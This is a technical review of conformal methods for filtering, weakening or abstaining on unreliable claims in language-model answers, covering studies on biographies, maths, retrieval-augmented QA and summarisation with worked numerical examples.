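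The main reason was that the models were wrong too often. On one set of questions that people had typed into Google, the models averaged 80% errors, and Kotte's methods could not certify any threshold at a 20% error limit. On a task of extracting structured data, the error rate was 3%, and the methods could certify a threshold without withholding any answers. Raising the limit to 40% helped somewhat. The best method then succeeded in 28% of cases on finding names and 13% on question answering. His preprint does not test claim filters.

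Claim filters have an advantage over systems that can only accept or reject whole answers, because deleting the wrong claims can make an answer count as correct while keeping some of its content. Only about 30% of the GPT-4 biographies in Mohri and Hashimoto's study were entirely correct. Without deleting claims, a system would have to reject at least 62.5% of the biographies for 80% of the rest to be correct.

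Kotte's argument still applies to claim filters in a modified form. A filter that keeps the claims above a threshold keeps the top-scoring claim if it keeps any, so when that claim is incorrect, the filter has to return nothing or make an error. The usual all-correct guarantee counts empty answers as correct, so if the top-scoring claim is incorrect in a share μ of answers, the share of empty answers must be at least μ − α. If the error limit α applies only to non-empty answers, the minimum is again (μ − α)/(1 − α).

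Kotte recommends measuring μ on separate labelled data before calibrating. For a claim filter, this means checking only the highest-scoring claim in each answer. If that claim is wrong in 30% of answers and the error level is 10%, at least 20% of users will get an empty reply, or 22% if the 10% limit applies only to non-empty answers. A better scoring method might lower these percentages, but a larger calibration set won't.

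## Turning the kept claims back into an answer

After applying its threshold, a filter has a list of claims. Most users want prose, so a merger usually rewrites the list as an answer. The statistical guarantee covers the list, and it extends to the prose only if the merger preserves the meaning of the claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto state this as a formal assumption. If M is the merger and c₁ to cₙ are the kept claims, then

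the reference entails M(c₁, …, cₙ) if and only if it entails every one of c₁, …, cₙ

In other words, the prose is correct exactly when all the kept claims are. The limit on errors requires only that correct claims always produce correct prose. Adding something false while merging the claims violates that condition, but dropping a claim normally doesn't, because the shorter text asserts less.

### What a merger can add

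Joining two sentences often means saying how they are related, and the relation may be new information.

| Kept claims | Merged sentence | What the merger added |
|---|---|---|
| The factory closed in 2009. The mayor resigned in 2009. | The mayor resigned in 2009 because the factory closed. | A cause |
| She moved to Leeds in 1998. She founded a clinic. | In 1998 she moved to Leeds and founded a clinic. | A date for the clinic |
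| He studied under a Nobel laureate. He wrote a book with Ann Lee. | He wrote a book with Ann Lee, the Nobel laureate who had taught him. | A link between two people |

Each merged sentence could be false even if both of the original claims are true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried to prevent this through their prompts. For questions people had typed into Google, they warned GPT-4 that some parts of the answer might seem unrelated and told it not to add information or reasoning to connect them. The published outputs still contain small additions. One says that injuries "unfortunately" derailed a baseball pitcher's career, though the original answer did not include that word. This addition doesn't affect the guarantee because their labelling rules count opinions as correct, but adding a false cause or date would.

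The effect on the guarantee is similar to that of a lenient labeller:

P(the final text contains an error) ≤ α + P(the merger adds an error to correct claims)

If α is 0.1 and the merger adds a false link to 4% of answers, the guaranteed share of correct answers falls from 90% to 86%. Mohri and Hashimoto do not report how often their merger adds errors. A developer could estimate this by splitting a sample of merged answers into claims again and looking for claims missing from the list of kept claims.

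Another option is to calibrate on the merged text. For each calibration answer, the program runs the merger at every threshold that would change the list, and someone labels each resulting text. Mohri and Hashimoto's main theorem covers this case without any assumption about how well the merger works, as long as an empty list produces a text that makes no claims. If the merger tends to introduce errors, calibration sets a stricter threshold. The drawback is the extra labelling, since an answer with ten claims can produce ten different merged texts, and the labeller has to check each one for new errors.

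Avoiding merging is simpler. A system can list the kept claims, or highlight them in the original answer and grey out the rest. Neither method creates new sentences, although highlighting can leave in errors that the splitter missed. As a compromise, Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the claims alongside the prose so they can check one against the other.

### Claims that depend on one another

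Even without a merger, deleting one claim can change what a reader learns from the others. Suppose a model answers a question about painting a wall:

- One litre of this paint covers 10 square metres.
- The wall has an area of 30 square metres.
- You therefore need three litres.

If the filter deletes a claim that a conclusion depends on, the conclusion remains but the reader can't see where it came from. If the deleted claim was wrong, the conclusion probably is too, but it may still get a high score because the model repeats it in every new answer.

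One of Mohri and Hashimoto's maths problems asked for the sum of all integers satisfying two inequalities. GPT-4 wrongly gave these integers as −7 and 7. The filter deleted that claim but kept the statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. This statement is true, so the answer counts as correct under the guarantee, but the integers are −8 and −7 and their sum is −15. In a biography of an Indian high jumper, the filter removed the claim that he had polio. The final text still describes him as pursuing sport "despite his condition", but doesn't identify the condition.

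A true claim can also mislead when its qualification is missing. Suppose an answer makes two correct claims about a drug:

- The drug reduced strokes by 30%.
- The trial included only people who had already had a stroke.

If the second claim scores below the threshold and is deleted, a reader may conclude that the drug helps everyone. The shorter text then seems to say more than the longer one, although in theory removing a claim makes a text vaguer and so cannot make a correct text incorrect. The guarantee does not account for this, because the labeller judges each claim separately and would probably mark the first one correct. A stricter error level may make the problem worse, since the filter then deletes more claims, including qualifications.

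In a mild example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 answered a question about John Estes by listing four people with that name. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes and doesn't mention that there are others.

### Keeping only claims whose support survives

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address the first of these problems, conclusions kept without their premises. They call a sequence of claims coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the question, the reference and the claims before it. They leave the meaning of "deduce" to the labeller, since a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The reference can also depend on the question. For example, it can usually include the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational, but not when the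 question asks for a proof of that fact.

In one of their examples, a model uses the formula for compound interest. An ordinary filter deleted the formula but kept the explanations of three of its letters. Their filter kept the formula as well. It works as follows:

1. A language model draws a graph of the claims, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it.
2. The program scores every claim, in this case by resampling.
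3. At each possible threshold, it removes the claims that score too low, then removes any claim that relies on them, directly or through other claims.
4. For each calibration answer, it starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it until the remaining claims are no longer coherently factual.
5. It ranks the thresholds at which this happens and picks one in the same way as ordinary split conformal filtering.

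Take an answer with four claims:

| Claim | Relies on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0.9 |
| B | A | 0.5 |
| C | B | 0.8 |
| D | A | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.6, an ordinary filter keeps A, C and D. The graph filter keeps only A and D, because C relies on B. With a threshold of 0.4, both filters keep all four claims.

The graph can also lead to a looser threshold. Suppose this is a calibration answer and C is its only error. An ordinary filter records 0.8, the score of the highest-scoring incorrect claim. The graph filter keeps C only if it also keeps B, so it records 0.5. Errors that follow from doubtful steps therefore cause fewer deletions in other answers. GPT-4o also added arrows between incorrect claims, which may be why its graphs worked slightly better than ones the researchers drew by hand for ten problems.

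The guarantee holds even if the graph is wrong, provided the labellers judge the sets of claims the filter would keep. To save labour, the researchers also tried labelling each claim once, by asking whether it would be true if everything it relied on were true. These labels assume the graph is right, so a missing arrow could hide an unsupported step. On maths problems, thresholds set with these labels still met their targets when the researchers checked the results with direct judgements.

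On GPT-4's solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's maths dataset, the filter kept close to 80% of claims when 90% of the filtered solutions were coherently factual. When 85% were, it kept nearly 90% of claims. These figures partly reflect the quality of the original solutions, 72% of which contained no errors. At stricter error levels, averaging each claim's score with the median score of the claims that rely on it gave the best results and still kept at least 40% of claims.

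Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets under the stricter definition because it often kept steps without the claims that supported them. Deleting the unsupported steps afterward solved that problem but removed more than necessary. The share of coherent solutions rose above the target, and at a given error level fewer claims remained than when the calibration used the graph.

Coherent solutions were also easier for a language model to check. When the two filters produced different outputs, Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each one contained an error. It misjudged 19% of the coherent outputs and 37% of the others. The researchers did not test this with people. The coherent filter was no better at preserving final answers. With either filter, 64% of the error-free outputs included the correct final answer at an error level of 10%.

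The researchers then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. When the model worked without a filtered solution, 28% of its answers contained errors.

| Error level of the filter | Errors after completing a coherent solution | Errors after completing an ordinary filtered solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

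Completing the partial answers left by the filter produces full answers with fewer mistakes, but the guarantee does not cover the new text. At the 5% level, the completed solutions had twice the error rate guaranteed for the partial ones.

The method made eight language-model calls per question, which cost less than $0.10 in total with GPT models. Getting a good graph is harder. The researchers checked ten graphs from each of two models, and only four from Llama-3.1-70B met their formal requirements. All ten from GPT-4o did, though GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions.

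### From mathematics to factual prose

When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the results were "nonsensical" and contained loops, in which two claims each relied on the other. This is not surprising, because most claims in a biography stand alone. A person's birthplace, for example, does not follow from their occupation. An ordinary filter can therefore usually handle these claims separately. In a legal analysis or an explanation of a diagnosis, claims are more likely to build on one another, as they do in a maths solution, but the researchers did not test the method on such texts.

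In factual prose, a sentence can also depend on another without being deduced from it. A phrase such as "his condition" needs an earlier sentence to explain it, and a trial result may need a sentence about who took part. Coherent factuality does not require the sentence about participants, because the claim that a drug reduced strokes by 30% follows from the trial report with or without it. A developer could add an arrow to the graph from that sentence to the result, so that the filter never kept the result without it. The proof would still hold, since it works with any graph, but the guarantee would cover such cases only if the labellers also marked the result as misleading when it appeared without the sentence about participants.

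### Making a claim vaguer

Another approach is to weaken a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. For example, the false claim that Marie Curie was born in 1869 could become the true claim that she was born in the 1860s.

Jiang and colleagues automate this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. They build a series of nested sets, each adding more groups, and ask a language model to write one claim that covers everything in a set. Larger sets produce vaguer claims. The model tended to ignore groups containing false answers, so they described the groups as the beliefs of someone who might be mistaken, rather than as facts.

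A vaguer claim should be true whenever the more specific one is, but a prompt can't ensure this. A model might write "in the 1860s" for one set and "before 1865" for a larger one. Jiang and colleagues therefore calibrate with Learn Then Test, whose high-probability guarantee still holds when some rewrites are imperfect. The method requires extra samples, a grouping step and several rewrites.

There is some evidence that weakening claims works better than deleting them in long answers. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also adjusts how specific each claim is, attributes this finding to Goren and colleagues' work on Selective Abstraction. The benefit probably depends on the type of claim. Dates, places and quantities have obvious weaker versions, but it is hard to find a useful weaker version of "she founded the clinic".

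### Regenerating rejected parts

A system can also have the model rewrite a claim that fails. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* does this for scientific reasoning. The model writes one step at a time. The system checks each step against rules such as conservation of energy and against any equations or images in the problem, and it also uses a neural model to assess the step. If a step fails, the model writes a new one, using only the accepted steps as context.

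On a set of physics problems, this approach needed an average of 2.16 generation attempts, about 16 checks and 53 seconds per problem. The paper reports that 50.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, and that its scientific validity score was 91.7%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from regeneration, because the system used a different base model, Doubao from ByteDance. The paper's tables also give two different figures for the full system's accuracy on maths problems, 48.9% and 47.9%.

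The paper claims the usual conformal guarantee. It argues that exchangeability still holds because each answer's graph depends only on the question and the answer. This is valid if the calibration answers come from the same regeneration process with the same settings. A threshold calibrated on ordinary first attempts would not support the guarantee, because repeated attempts create more chances for a wrong step to pass the checker.

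Suppose a model gets a hard step wrong 90% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct step and 10% of incorrect ones. If the system deletes rejected steps, it shows an incorrect step 9% of the time, a correct one 10% of the time and nothing the remaining 81%. If it instead retries until a step passes, it always shows a step, and 47% of the steps it shows are wrong (9 out of 19). A 10% error limit therefore holds only with deletion, even though the checker is equally accurate in both cases.

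### Choosing among complete answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* leaves each answer intact and calibrates which answers the system may show. The model writes 20 answers to a question. The system scores each claim assuming the earlier claims in the same answer are correct, then multiplies these scores to score the whole answer. It rejects answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the others at random. "I don't know" is always an option, so the system always has something safe to return.

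In the experiments, "I don't know" starts with a probability of 10% and each of the 20 answers starts with 4.5%. If six answers pass the threshold, their probabilities total 27%, and the probability of "I don't know" rises to 10/(10 + 27), or about 27%. If one of the six contains an error, the probability of showing it is 4.5/37, or about 12%. If no answers pass, the system always says "I don't know".

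To set the threshold, the program calculates this error probability for each calibration question at every possible threshold. The probability can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, so the program replaces each value with the highest one at that threshold or any stricter one. It then chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the average of these values within the error level, counting the new question as a certain error.

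The guarantee is exact for a system that draws a fixed number of answers and chooses among them in this way. It is only approximate for the method's larger goal of sampling from all the high-scoring answers the model could write, but it becomes exact as the number of samples grows. As with claim filters, the guarantee holds on average over questions and counts a refusal as correct.

Sampling and labelling take the most work. Each new question and each calibration question needs 20 answers, and every calibration answer needs a label. The biography experiment used 632 calibration questions, so it needed 12,640 labelled answers. GPT-5.4 labelled them using the person's Wikipedia article as the reference. Labelling this many answers by hand would be impractical for most developers.

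They compared the method with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter that deletes whole sentences and needs no merger. Both met their error targets on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. On maths problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete when the target was for at least 60% of answers to be error-free. Posterior sampling produced far more complete solutions, and the answers it did give were more likely to be complete at stricter targets.

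GPT-5.4 rated biographies from posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than filtered ones at strict targets, but only when refusals were excluded. With refusals included, the filter scored higher because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain an error. Posterior sampling can only choose among answers the model writes, so it often has to refuse when asked about people the model has learned little about.

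## What filtering achieves in open-domain question answering

Open-domain questions can be about almost anything, from a journalist's career to the cast of a film series. Claim filters have made long answers to such questions much more reliable, but often by deleting half the text. When an answer is a single fact, a filter can only show it or withhold it.

### GPT-4's answers in 2024

The best-known results come from Mohri and Hashimoto, who ran their experiments on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They gave it 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries typed into Google, and labelled every claim in the answers by hand. They checked the error rate on the 1,000 random half splits described earlier. To measure how much text the filter removed, they filtered each answer with a threshold set on the other 49 answers in the same set.

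| Questions | Error-free answers before filtering | Error-free answers after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |

The paper also gives the starting rate for biographies as 30%, which differs from the other figure by two or three answers out of 50. The gain on Natural Questions depends on how the filter handled a few answers too. If 78% of 50 answers were free of error, only 11 contained a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's unfiltered rate is about 65% to 87%.

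To meet an 80% target (an error level of 20%), the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies. It could instead have met the target by refusing to answer the hardest questions and leaving the other answers unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried ranking the claims within each answer, so that the filter would remove a similar share of every answer. This made the losses more even, but the filter removed more claims overall.

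One of the biographies was of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist. GPT-4 wrote that he was born in Toronto on July 30, 1942, was best known as a senior writer for *The Globe and Mail*, had written several books and taught at several universities, and was a three-time nominee for the Governor General's Award. The filter deleted his birth date, birthplace and award nominations, and kept his occupation, newspaper work, books and teaching. Mohri and Hashimoto report that a significant share of GPT-4's original answer was false and that the filter removed the false claims.

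GPT-4's biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, the Colombian high jumper, contained more precise details. It gave his date and town of birth, a gold medal at the 2013 South American Championships and a personal best of 2.31 metres. The filter removed every claim, even his nationality and his sport, because none scored high enough. The merger's instructions were to say in such cases that it did not know enough, and the user received a sentence about being "uncertain about the specific details". The style of the original paragraph would not have warned a reader that the model's support for it was so weak.

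In these examples, the surviving claims are often the least specific. A vague claim, such as that a journalist has written "several books", is hard to get wrong, and a model will probably repeat it each time it answers. The filtered biography of Katsunosuke Hori, a Japanese actor, says he is known for anime and video games but names none of them. Some precise facts survive, such as the birth date of the baseball pitcher Jesse Foppert. But someone who asks for a biography may already know the person's occupation and want the details the filter tends to remove.

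Filtering harmed answers less on Natural Questions, partly because GPT-4 made fewer errors and partly because many of the questions have one central answer. When asked for the Greek goddess of spring growth, GPT-4 named Persephone and explained her abduction by Hades and her yearly return. The filtered version left out the story but still answered the question, keeping her name and her title as queen of the underworld.

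### False claims in newer models' answers

How much a filter has to delete depends on how common false claims are and how well the scores identify them, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) points out. A stronger model should make fewer false claims, and so should a model given relevant documents.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* gives some indication of the rates for small open models. Its experiments used 300 long answers in each of eight categories, including biographies, cities, films and inventions, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. The results imply these rates of false claims:

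| Model | Share of claims that were false | Average precision of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | about 19% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 17% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | about 14% | 24% |

The middle column is an inference from the paper's test of random scores. If a program flags claims at random, the share that are false should be roughly the same among flagged claims as among all claims.

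The last column describes the best of six scores, all based on the models' own token probabilities. On average, across settings from strict to lenient, only about a quarter to a third of the claims it flagged were false, so a filter using it would delete roughly two or three correct claims for every false one. This is better than chance, but it helps explain why filtering can remove so much of an answer even when most of it is right.

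These models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what users of those systems see. But even a model with a false-claim rate of 2% could need a filter, because a long answer has many chances to contain an error. With 20 claims per answer and independent errors, about 67% of that model's answers would be free of error, compared with about 5% at a false-claim rate of 14%.

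Filtering can also remove much of an answer that has few errors. Noh and colleagues give the example of an answer comparing the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam, in which 19 of the 21 claims are true. The two false claims are that amitriptyline is not used for anxiety disorders and that confusion is not a typical side effect. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter meets its target in this example only by deleting many of the true claims. Noh and colleagues attribute this to the filter's dependence on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer. Their own method kept far more of this answer, although on average it kept only half of the claims in medical answers.

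### Answering from retrieved documents

Many question-answering systems now search for relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG reduces unsupported claims but does not guarantee any particular error rate, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a claim filter could guarantee one.

They used three sets of questions:

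| Questions | Full collection | Reference given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for biographies | 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| Competition maths problems | 12,446 problems | Background knowledge written by gpt-5-nano |
| Natural Questions | 10,000 queries | A passage containing the answer |

Many of the tests used smaller samples, including 1,050 maths problems and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions. A separate set of 198 biographies covered less famous people. The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with 117 billion.

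The researchers assumed perfect retrieval, meaning every reference contained the answer or enough information to work it out. This separates the effect of filtering from that of poor search, but it also makes the results a best case, since a real search can return the wrong page or miss the relevant paragraph.

Before any filtering, giving the models references made their answers considerably better. The gain was largest for biographies and Natural Questions, where a model may lack the relevant facts. On biographies of less famous people, Qwen3-4B with a reference did about as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Increasing Qwen3 from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters helped much more than increasing it further to 8 billion.

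#### Measuring whether the filtered answer is useful

The usual measure of success is the share of filtered answers with no incorrect claim, and it counts an empty answer as a success. Chen and colleagues added four measures that show whether anything useful remains:

- The **non-empty rate** is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous factuality** is the share of non-empty answers with no incorrect claim.
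- **Sufficient correctness** is the share of answers with enough correct information for a reader to work out the answer to the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness** compares the number of sufficient answers after filtering with the number before it.

The first two measures show the effect of the empty answers discussed earlier. Sufficient correctness is meant to catch answers that are accurate but leave out what the user needs, such as a biography that says almost nothing or an answer that gives a concert's date when the user asked for the place. It also doesn't require one exact answer, which would make no sense for a biography. But gpt-5-nano judges whether an answer contains enough information, so the measure depends on that model's reliability.

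The fourth measure is meant to separate the filter's mistakes from the writing model's. If 800 of 1,000 original answers are sufficient and 600 still are after filtering, sufficient correctness is 60% and the conditional version is 75%. The filter caused 200 of the 400 failures, and the other 200 answers were already insufficient before filtering.

Chen and colleagues report that the conditional figure consistently matched or exceeded the ordinary one, as it necessarily does, because the two have the same numerator and the conditional figure's denominator is no larger. The gap was wider for maths and Natural Questions than for biographies, which means that more of the answers to those questions were insufficient before filtering.

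#### How well the filter worked

Filtering met its targets when the calibration answers resembled the test answers, but at high targets many outputs were empty or contained little information. When 90% or 95% of answers had to be free of error, every score tested kept only a limited share of the true claims. Giving the scoring model access to the reference raised that share and usually reduced the number of empty answers.

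Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. Larger Llama models did better, but Qwen3 results sometimes got worse as the models got larger. At a 95% target, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved sufficient answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version.

A small entailment model, which checks whether the reference supports a claim, matched or beat the language models' confidence scores on biographies. On maths problems, confidence scores kept more true claims and produced fewer empty answers. This is probably because a claim in a biography often restates a sentence from the Wikipedia page, while a step in a maths solution has to be worked out from the background material.

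The entailment model also needs much less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Chen and colleagues say the difference is more than 100-fold, but their estimates for a text of 2,000 tokens imply a ratio of about 29 for a single call. The larger figure would fit a comparison with confidence scores averaged over five calls, which improved the scores in their tests. Either way, a developer with good reference texts can probably start with the entailment model.

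### Changed and distracting inputs

The guarantee requires calibration questions and answers like those the filter will be used on. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when they differ. In one experiment, they filtered answers written by small open models, setting the threshold with either 50 calibration examples from the same model or 50 that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled in their GPT-4 study.

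With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest for maths. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target on answers from Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims. These scores did worse when the researchers switched to a Llama model.

The researchers conclude that developers should calibrate with the same writing and scoring models that they will use in practice. This is sensible, but the experiment changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much of the failure came from changing the writing model alone. GPT-4 wrote its answers without a reference and people labelled the claims using Google, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the new answers against a supplied text. Chance also plays a part, because with 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true success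 rate typically varies by about four percentage points from one calibration set to another.

In a harsher experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, but left the calibration answers unchanged. To create these distractors, gpt-5-nano wrote a plausible false version of each true claim. A second prompt then asked the model whether it could have produced that version itself, and the program tried again until the answer was yes.

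The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the number of distractors rose. On maths problems, it fell quickly even when only 10% of the claims were replacements, perhaps because changing one number can make a step false but still convincing.

This test is hard to pass even with a good score, because it puts errors in nearly every answer. If an answer has 20 true claims, replacing 10% of them with false ones plants two errors. If the filter misses each planted error 5% of the time, independently of everything else, it lets at least one through in almost 10% of answers, and a success rate of 90% falls to about 81%.

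Adding distractors to the calibration answers restored the guarantee only when there were enough of them. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating with 10% left the success rate well below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought it back up, but made the threshold so strict that far more answers were empty, especially in maths.

The experiment shows that a developer who prepares for the worst case will get less useful answers to every question, including those with no misleading content. It does not show how often real answers contain misleading claims, because the researchers chose the rate and designed the claims to be convincing.

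### When the answer is a single fact

Many questions need only a name, a date or a place. If the model replies only "Persephone", the filter can either return that single claim or return nothing. Splitting the answer cannot help, and a partial correctness guarantee has no meaning.

Quach and colleagues left claim selection out of their experiments on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, because they considered the expected answers "short and fairly atomic". They prompted LLaMA-13B with 32 worked examples before each question and accepted its answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly, ignoring articles, capital letters and punctuation. This rule makes labelling easy, but a correct answer counts as wrong if it is in a form missing from the list.

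They instead offered the user a set of possible answers. Some of their stopping rules used the model's probabilities to decide when the set was good enough. On average across error levels, these rules produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that always drew the same number of samples. A short list of names is easier to use than several medical reports, but the user still has to work out which name is right.

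The alternative is calibrated abstention, also called selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its estimated risk of error is low. This resembles filtering an answer that contains a single claim, but the two methods usually limit different error rates.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 trivia questions correctly, and a developer tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers shown |
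|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate | 700 | 100 | 10% | 14% |
| Strict | 450 | 45 | 4.5% | 10% |

A claim filter with a 10% error level can use the moderate threshold because withheld answers count as correct. Guaranteeing a 10% error rate among the answers shown requires the strict threshold, which withholds 195 more correct answers but provides the guarantee most users would expect.

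The conformal filter's guarantee is weaker but proven. Phillips and colleagues used a simpler rule for abstention, choosing the most lenient threshold at which the observed error rate among answered calibration questions was no higher than the target. This rule leaves no margin for sampling error. If the system answers 100 calibration questions and gets ten wrong, it meets a 10% target, but the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 6% to 17%. Learn Then Test can add a margin, but the system would then refuse more questions.

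Phillips and colleagues tested their rule on trivia and medical questions, with target error rates between 5% and 30%. They measured the average gap between the target and the error rate on new questions. Adding the probe described earlier to the uncertainty scores usually narrowed the gap.

Thresholds based on uncertainty alone missed strict error targets by a wide margin on Ministral 8B's answers to biomedical questions. The model's consistent errors explain some of this gap, but part of it may arise because the researchers recorded the model's ordinary error rate whenever a threshold made the system refuse every question. A high recorded error rate at a strict target could therefore mean either that users saw many wrong answers or that they saw no answers.

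Phillips and colleagues argue that a score that ranks answers well overall can still fail at strict targets, where only the answers with the lowest estimated risk remain.

A system that handles both kinds of question could ask the model for a fuller reply and filter that. Mohri and Hashimoto's results on Natural Questions came from such fuller replies. But the extra sentences don't make the central fact more likely to be right. If the model names the wrong goddess, the filter can at best delete her name, leaving the user with background information about Greek myths.

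### What the guarantee says about an answer

For questions like those in the calibration set, the guarantee limits how often a filtered answer contains a claim that the reference does not support. It does not cover how much of the original answer is left or whether what remains addresses the question.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's study, GPT-4 was asked for the actors in *Fast & Furious* and listed 20 with their roles. Filtering cut the list to 14. The six removed include Kurt Russell and Helen Mirren, who both appear in the series. The shorter list still counts as correct because leaving actors out doesn't make the remaining entries false. The list isn't described as the full cast, but a reader who assumed it was would be mistaken.

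A filtered answer can also be correct without answering the question. Another query asked where the Beatles gave their final live performance, and the filtered answer correctly named the rooftop of the Apple Corps building in London. If the filter had kept only the date, January 30, 1969, the answer would still have counted as correct. Retention would not reveal this failure because it gives the date and the place equal weight, but a measure such as sufficient correctness would.

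The guarantee can also hold for a wrong answer. Suppose the reference is an old copy of a company's Wikipedia page, and the company has since replaced its chief executive. Checking claims against that page would count the former executive's name as correct and the current one's as an error.

True claims count as errors when the reference doesn't mention them. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the reference was a single passage, so a true fact from elsewhere would fail. They reduced this problem by instructing the writing model to use only the supplied text. In their maths tests, gpt-5-nano wrote the references, so a solution that repeated a mistake in its reference could pass.

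Both studies report results on Natural Questions, but their figures measure different things. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims using Google, so anything they found there could support a claim. Chen and colleagues checked claims against one passage, so meeting a 90% target in their tests showed only that the filtered answers were faithful to that passage.

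## What filtering achieves in summarisation and report writing

When a model summarises a document, a filter can compare each sentence with that document instead of relying on a model's memory, so unsupported sentences should be easier to catch than false claims in a biography. But a summary can also fail by leaving out something the reader needs, and deleting sentences can only make that worse.

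Both errors are common. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports faithfulness scores of 79% to 87% for long summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4 checking each sentence. For medical summaries, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites hallucination rates from 1–2% in controlled note-writing to 42% of summaries in another study, and omission rates from 3–4% to 47%. These rates vary partly because the studies count errors differently.

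### The 2023 experiments

Quach and colleagues tested their sentence selection on news summaries and chest X-ray reports. For the summaries, they fine-tuned T5-XL, a Google model with about three billion parameters, on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of articles with human-written summaries. For the reports, they joined an image encoder to GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, and trained the pair on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. Both models are very weak by 2026 standards, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

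The researchers compared three scores for selecting sentences from up to 20 sampled summaries or reports per input:

- the likelihood of the sentence under the model that wrote it
- the output of a separate classifier, which for news was an entailment model
- a random number

The experiment consisted of 100 trials with different splits of the data. It measured the error rate, the number of sentences kept and recall, which is the share of sentences in the human text that closely match at least one kept sentence. Filtering with the classifier kept more sentences and had higher recall than filtering by likelihood, probably because the classifier evaluates each sentence separately.

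### A label based on shared words

Quach and colleagues needed a correctness label for every sentence in up to 20 samples for each of thousands of inputs, too many to check by hand. They therefore counted a sentence as correct if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence of the human-written text was at least 0.4, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the sentences have m and n words, the usual score is

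2L/(m + n)

Identical sentences score 1, and sentences with no words in common score 0. Here are three comparisons:

| Human sentence | Model's sentence | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earthquake and tsunami hit Japan in March 2011. | The earthquake and tsunami hit Japan in March 2001. | 0.89 | Correct |
| There is no effusion. | There is an effusion. | 0.75 | Correct |
| The earthquake and tsunami hit Japan in March 2011. | Biologists say the environmental threat is small. | 0.13 | Incorrect |

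The human sentences come from the two datasets, and the first two model sentences are invented. In the first row, eight of nine words match, so the score is 16/18 despite the wrong year. The second model sentence reverses a medical finding and still passes easily. The biologists' sentence comes from one of the model's summaries, and it fails because the human summary left that detail out, even if the article supports it.

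The label is therefore too lenient about small factual changes and too strict about the choice of topic. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes a study by Maynez and colleagues in which over 30% of machine-written summaries contained hallucinated content and ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness.

### What the program highlighted

One news example, with an error level of 30%, concerns part of a boat found off the coast of Oregon. The program sampled 19 summaries, discarded near-duplicates and kept eight. It highlighted the point most of them shared, in sentences such as "Ship debris found off Oregon coast may be from 2011 Japan tsunami," but not minor details such as the biologists' remark about the environment.

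By the stated rule this result is an error, although it gives a reader the main point and little else. The human summary, as printed in the paper, does not mention Oregon. Its three sentences cover the disposal of the debris, the fish found with it and the date of the tsunami. The highlighted sentence is closest to the one about fish, because both contain "debris" and "found" in that order, but it scores only 0.19. An error level of 30% permits such errors in three articles out of ten.

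The labels printed for whole summaries are even odder. A summary needed a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 to be marked acceptable. The only one marked acceptable scores about 0.19 by the formula above, while one marked unacceptable, which mentions both the landfill and the Japanese fish, scores about 0.35. Perhaps the printed reference is incomplete, or the researchers calculated the score differently.

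The X-ray examples used an error level of 70%, so up to seven selections in ten could contain a wrong sentence. That is too high for hospital use, and the examples give little evidence of how the method would perform at a stricter level.

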